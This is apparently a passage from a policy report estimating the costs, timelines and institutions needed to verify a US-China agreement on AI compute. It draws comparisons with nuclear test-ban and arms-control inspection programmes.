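Small prototypes already exist or are under construction. Amodo, a hardware firm, describes its own pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps with re-running computations on one rack of NVIDIA chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates several racks as a test site. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the equipment there, controls the test plan, and publishes failures as well as successes.

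The low case uses three years, the length of the proposed programme, and the high case uses five, the time the xenon laboratories needed. Scher and Thiergart's upper estimate for a FlexHEG is two years, so a concentrated effort on one device might be faster.

### Adversarial and joint testing

The closest available price for a complete test site is the RAND estimate that IFP cites for a data centre secure against theft. The low figure assumes that both countries share one $37 million pilot site and offer $4 million in prizes, for a total of $41 million. The high figure assumes a $345 million full-scale site in each country and ten $3 million racks for contest teams, for a total of $720 million.

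The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, is a precedent for using sites in both countries. The CTBT's prototype data centre in Arlington is a better guide to cost. The Pentagon's funding for it in fiscal 1997 was $20.3 million, worth about $41 million today, so five years at that rate would cost about $204 million.

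The tests should measure how often inspectors catch a cheat, how often they wrongly suspect an honest host, and how much secret information they learn. The tests could also show which rules can't be verified. IFP suggests testing mock agreements that range from a ban on training to a rule that developers may train a model further only to make it safer. It warns that the safety-only rule may be impossible to verify even in principle, which negotiators would want to know before proposing it.

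This stage could reasonably take two to five years. The shared trial of xenon systems in Freiburg took about two years, and the Arlington centre ran worldwide for five.

### Deployment and upkeep

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete inspection design, sets a target that added equipment cost less than 10 percent of the value of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The author chose these limits because governments and companies might accept them, so equipment that works may cost more. Four million AI chips are worth about $120 billion, so equipment to monitor them would cost $1.2 billion to $12 billion at these limits.

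Upkeep is harder to estimate. The IMS has cost 5.6 times as much in total as its stations cost to install and upgrade. Applying that ratio to AI equipment gives a total of $6.7 billion to $67 billion, but the ratio reflects 29 years of spending. The CTBTO's budgets, excluding the stations, average about $89 million a year, or 16 percent of the station cost. At that rate, five years of upkeep would add 80 percent to the price of AI equipment, bringing the total to between $2.2 billion and $21.6 billion.

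Even the yearly upkeep rate may not apply to AI inspection. Routine maintenance should be cheaper, because a data centre already has power, fast connections and technicians, while many monitoring stations are in remote places. But AI hardware needs replacing much sooner. If inspectors had to replace $1.2 billion of equipment every five years, they would buy it six times in 29 years. With upkeep at 16 percent a year, the total would reach $12.8 billion, almost eleven times the first purchase.

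| Stage | Low | High | Nuclear comparison | Source of the AI figures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | $30 million | $185 million | Warhead programme, $56 million; Montana array, $102 million | Ammann and Dalrymple; AI Forge awards; IFP's test cluster | 3–5 years |
| Adversarial and joint testing | $41 million | $720 million | Arlington data centre, about $204 million | IFP's prizes, contest and pilot site | 2–5 years |
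| Deployment and five years of upkeep | $2.2 billion | $21.6 billion | IMS yearly upkeep, 16% of station cost | Draft design's target of 1–10% of hardware value | 1–5 years to install |

The installation times are the least certain. The draft design is meant to take weeks or months to install, using parts already on sale, but new chip features would take several years to spread. The stages could also overlap.

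Baker's rough calculations from 2023 are more encouraging. He estimated that the direct cost of inspecting large-scale AI development would be no more than what states accept for inspecting civil nuclear material. This estimate includes inspectors' funding and interruptions to the sites, but not the cost of building new functions into chips. Baker also found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. A first AI agreement could similarly start with a tenth of the chips, which would require $120 million of equipment at the 1 percent target.

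### Ten million dollars a year

Ammann and Dalrymple's budget works out at $10 million a year. Vela Uniform's funding peaked in 1961 at $711 million a year in today's money, about 71 times as much. Funding for AI inspection doesn't need to match that figure, since Vela paid for test explosions and a worldwide network of stations.

ARPA's later budgets are a fairer comparison. Its lowest recorded annual spending on seismic research between 1970 and 1987 was $8 million, in 1979, worth about $35 million today. The AI proposal is about half the size of the warhead programme, which averaged $19 million a year and produced prototypes but never got a finished system into use.

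Prototypes and testing together cost $71 million over five years in the low case and $905 million over ten years in the high case, or about $14 million and $90 million a year. The proposed budget could therefore pay for early prototypes, but it would not cover serious testing unless companies donated most of the hardware. For comparison, IFP wants Congress to give all of CAISI at least $84 million a year.

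### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Private companies own most of the chips, models and data that inspectors would check. Private ownership makes prototypes cheaper, because companies can contribute servers and engineers. But it probably makes deployment slower and more expensive, because governments would have to bind chip makers, data centre operators and AI developers by law, and each has secrets to protect.

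Hiring AI inspectors would also cost more than hiring weapons inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A staff of 100, about as many inspectors as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has, would cost at most $13 million a year at weapons inspectors' pay and at least $50 million at the engineers' pay. An inspectorate could fill many posts with ordinary technicians, but it would need some people whom AI companies also want to hire.

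AI hardware changes within a few years, while a seismic station can operate for decades. Frequent replacement raises the cost of upkeep and shortens how long a new inspection device is useful. These problems would be smallest for devices that technicians can attach to different generations of chips. Frequent replacement also gives manufacturers regular opportunities to add better security.

Software changes faster still. IFP cites evidence that developers may be cutting the computing needed to train a given model by a factor of at least ten each year. At a tenfold gain each year, training becomes 20 times as efficient in about 16 months. If sensors at a site with 100,000 chips cannot account for the work of 5,000 of them, those 5,000 could by then train a model that previously required all 100,000. Sensors that are precise enough when governments sign an agreement could therefore be inadequate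 before technicians finish installing them.

Inspectors would therefore have to revise their methods often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. The draft design limits the expense of revision by keeping its network taps simple and fixed. A separate, programmable system would analyse what the taps record, so inspectors could apply a new rule without buying new taps.

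The CTBT's 321 stations can monitor the whole planet because a large explosion sends signals across continents. Computing produces no comparable signal, so an AI inspector needs equipment at every covered site, and costs rise with the number of data centres.

AI may speed up research on inspection technology. IFP reports an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on an open problem in AI safety for about five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the humans by 23 percent. Similar gains in writing and checking inspection software would make prototypes faster and cheaper to build. But attackers can use the same models, so red teams would have to repeat their tests whenever a much better model came out. AI also cannot speed up a government's decision to admit inspectors.

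### Watching data centres from space

Satellites can help find sites that the host has not declared, which equipment inside declared sites cannot do. Photographs can show a large building going up, along with its power lines and cooling equipment. Infrared sensors can then show whether the building is giving off heat, because almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. If each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, a site with 100,000 chips releases about 150 megawatts of heat. IFP cites a projection that a single training run could need between 4 and 14 gigawatts by 2030, as much as several nuclear reactors produce.

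Smaller sites are much easier to hide. A cluster of 5,000 chips would release 7.5 megawatts, about as much as a factory might, and a government could hide it inside one. Satellites also cannot tell an AI data centre from one doing other work, or show who is using it. According to IFP, the White House says the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained one of its models on advanced chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A satellite search of China would have missed that training run.

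IFP therefore wants intelligence agencies to combine images with intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales. Outside researchers could help too. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examined 24 IAEA tools and considered which had an AI equivalent. It gave a high rating to a public database of news, company announcements, patents and hardware shipments, which researchers could build without anyone's permission. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre rated poorly because they require an international body with the power to demand them.

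The cost estimate leaves out satellites and other intelligence work, much as Cold War budgets did. The omission could be large, since Krass roughly assigned $1 billion a year of US intelligence budgets in the mid-1990s to arms control, or about $2.1 billion in today's money. But most of the satellites would fly anyway, so the added cost of looking for data centres should be far smaller.

An agreement could make satellites more useful at little expense. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 33 arms control treaties and found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means (a country's own monitoring systems, such as satellites) and seven against hiding things from them. All 17 were in two-party treaties. The United States and China could similarly agree not to bury or disguise large data centres.

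### Which institution should do what

A research agency such as DARPA is best placed to start several competing designs. It can accept that most will fail, as ARPA did with its early seismic and satellite projects. DARPA's AI Forge programme is already meant for work that companies neglect. But ARPA was poor at keeping seismic arrays running, so each AI project needs a named organization to take over the prototype if it succeeds.

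National laboratories are better suited to retaining specialists and to testing equipment by attacking it with secret methods. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed project at one of these laboratories could also cooperate with Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. The laboratories should not set their own requirements, because in the past they often built devices before anyone had planned the inspections they were meant for.

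CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already work with AI developers and could design common tests and publish error rates. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks the confidential computing that the British institute tried with Anthropic could already work at scale for ordinary commercial models. He doubts that the underlying chip technology could withstand a determined great power, and expects a more robust system to take a few years. China is not among the ten governments in the international network of such institutes, so another group would have to handle joint tests with Chinese specialists.

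A joint US-Chinese technical group could agree on what the inspection equipment must do and let both sides examine it. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes subgroups of technical officials and industry representatives, adapting an existing format for talks between the two militaries. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests a regular working group that would also include scientists and nongovernmental organizations. Either could do for AI what the Group of Scientific Experts did for the test ban, if its members had the time and equipment to run experiments as well as meet.

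An international body would be most useful for running verification once an agreement existed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new organization that would monitor computing continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong. It would resemble the OPCW in its dealings with industry and the CTBTO in its use of remote monitoring. Certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector.

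Companies and their customers also want trustworthy checks on AI, so AI inspection has a second use that warhead inspection lacked. But IFP points out that no organization is responsible for making sure inspection tools are ready if governments need them, so it proposes a consortium. The lack of a responsible organization may matter more than the exact budget, since many warhead prototypes had no agency waiting to use them.

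### The 2026 debate over nuclear lessons

Specialists disagree about how much technology contributed to nuclear agreements. Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* argues that nonproliferation succeeded largely because of technology, since rivals could not trust each other's promises until they could check them. Panda and James McKeon's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) agrees that missing technology limited verification but considers politics the main obstacle.

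The nuclear cases fit Panda's view better. Governments signed the 1963 treaty before the Vela satellites flew, and they left the Trilateral Initiative's equipment unused even after Russian security officials were satisfied with it. Still, the INF Treaty would have been much harder to conclude without a way to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25.

*Trust but Quantify*, a study of 31 agreements by Wan, Miars and colleagues, also supports the political explanation. It scores each agreement from 0 to 100 based on features such as how much access inspectors had and whether inspections were automatic. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while START I, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range missiles, scored 59. The researchers conclude that the strongest systems emerged where both sides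 had equal reason and ability to demand them. Small differences in score mean little because the researchers chose the weights, but the gap between these two treaties is large.

This finding complicates the proposal for a new international inspectorate, because Wan and colleagues also found that agreements among many countries tend to have weaker verification. Andersson Sundén and colleagues answer that hundreds of states cannot all inspect one another, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The United States and China can address both points by starting with a strong two-party system that other countries join later, though those countries may reject rules they did not help to write.

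*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) raises a more serious problem for funders of better sensors, which is that inspectors who learn more about compliance may also learn more about secrets. A host that fears spying restricts access, which leaves uncertainty about whether it is cheating. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better technology can make this cycle worse, because AI can infer a laboratory's schedule or a country's computing capacity from records that seem harmless.

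The INF Treaty, which kept inspectors at a missile plant in each country for years, shows that governments can sometimes escape this cycle. But those inspectors were looking for one type of missile, while an AI data centre may hold commercial, scientific and military work at once. Daley would require equipment to keep evidence of compliance separate from other information, and let the host check what inspectors collected. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods work against a hostile state. Money for testing should therefore pay one team to hide forbidden work and another to extract secrets from the inspection data.

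Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. Panda warns against judging verification by the worst case. One practical reason, given in the draft AI design, is that a state that wants to stay in an agreement while cheating has to avoid detection every time. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of catching a hidden training run on any given day, their chance of catching it within 20 days is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. This assumes that the days are independent and that inspectors can tell cheating from an equipment fault. The draft treats faults as a serious difficulty because a cheating state could blame them for a real discrepancy.

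A high chance of detection does not guarantee a timely warning. Daley notes that inspectors who discover a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model have learned something, but too late to warn anyone. He therefore considers the Group of Scientific Experts, which took twenty years, a poor model for the pace of AI research. He recommends short rounds of testing that specialists can begin unofficially.

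Policy researchers also disagree over whether rivals should develop the tools together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues for research that both countries can trust. It would begin by turning broad safety goals into specific claims that someone can check. IFP would put speed ahead of joint development. The xenon programme suggests a compromise in which the United States and China could each build a system and then compare the two in one laboratory, as the four xenon developers did. This would save time without requiring either country to trust the other's design.

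### The case against paying before a treaty is in sight

One objection to early funding is that governments may never use the results. In September, as he prepared to lead the US delegation to that month's talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause," because China would not. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue announced after the talks includes no verification or enforcement. The outlook for nuclear agreements is no better. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear powers turning to deterrence instead of cooperation, with new American missile defences and a larger French arsenal.

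Early designs might also not suit the eventual agreement. British and Norwegian researchers learned that the design of inspection equipment depends heavily on what the treaty allows, and AI inspection equipment would become outdated much faster than theirs. A government could reasonably prefer to spend the money on making its own AI systems safer, which is useful with or without a treaty.

The possible savings do not fully answer this objection. Prototypes and testing cost $71 million in the low case, about 6 percent of the $1.2 billion needed to equip four million chips. If an agreement were certain, this research would have to cut the risk of installing a useless system by six percentage points to pay for itself. If the chance of an agreement were one in ten, it would have to cut that risk by 59 points.

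The case for paying early therefore depends mainly on whether having tools ready makes an agreement more likely or brings it forward. The record on this is mixed. Earlier research sped up the INF neutron detector and the test ban network, but no treaty has used the warhead equipment. Panda and McKeon still advise preparing the technical work while political prospects look poor. If a serious AI accident made governments willing to negotiate, they might not wait five years for prototypes and tests.

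A government that is unsure could first fund work that would be useful under many possible agreements, or without one. This includes test sites, published error rates, training for specialists and stronger security for commercial chips. The government could postpone mass production until negotiators had agreed on what to inspect. The main exception is any feature that manufacturers must build into the chips, which would need an earlier start.
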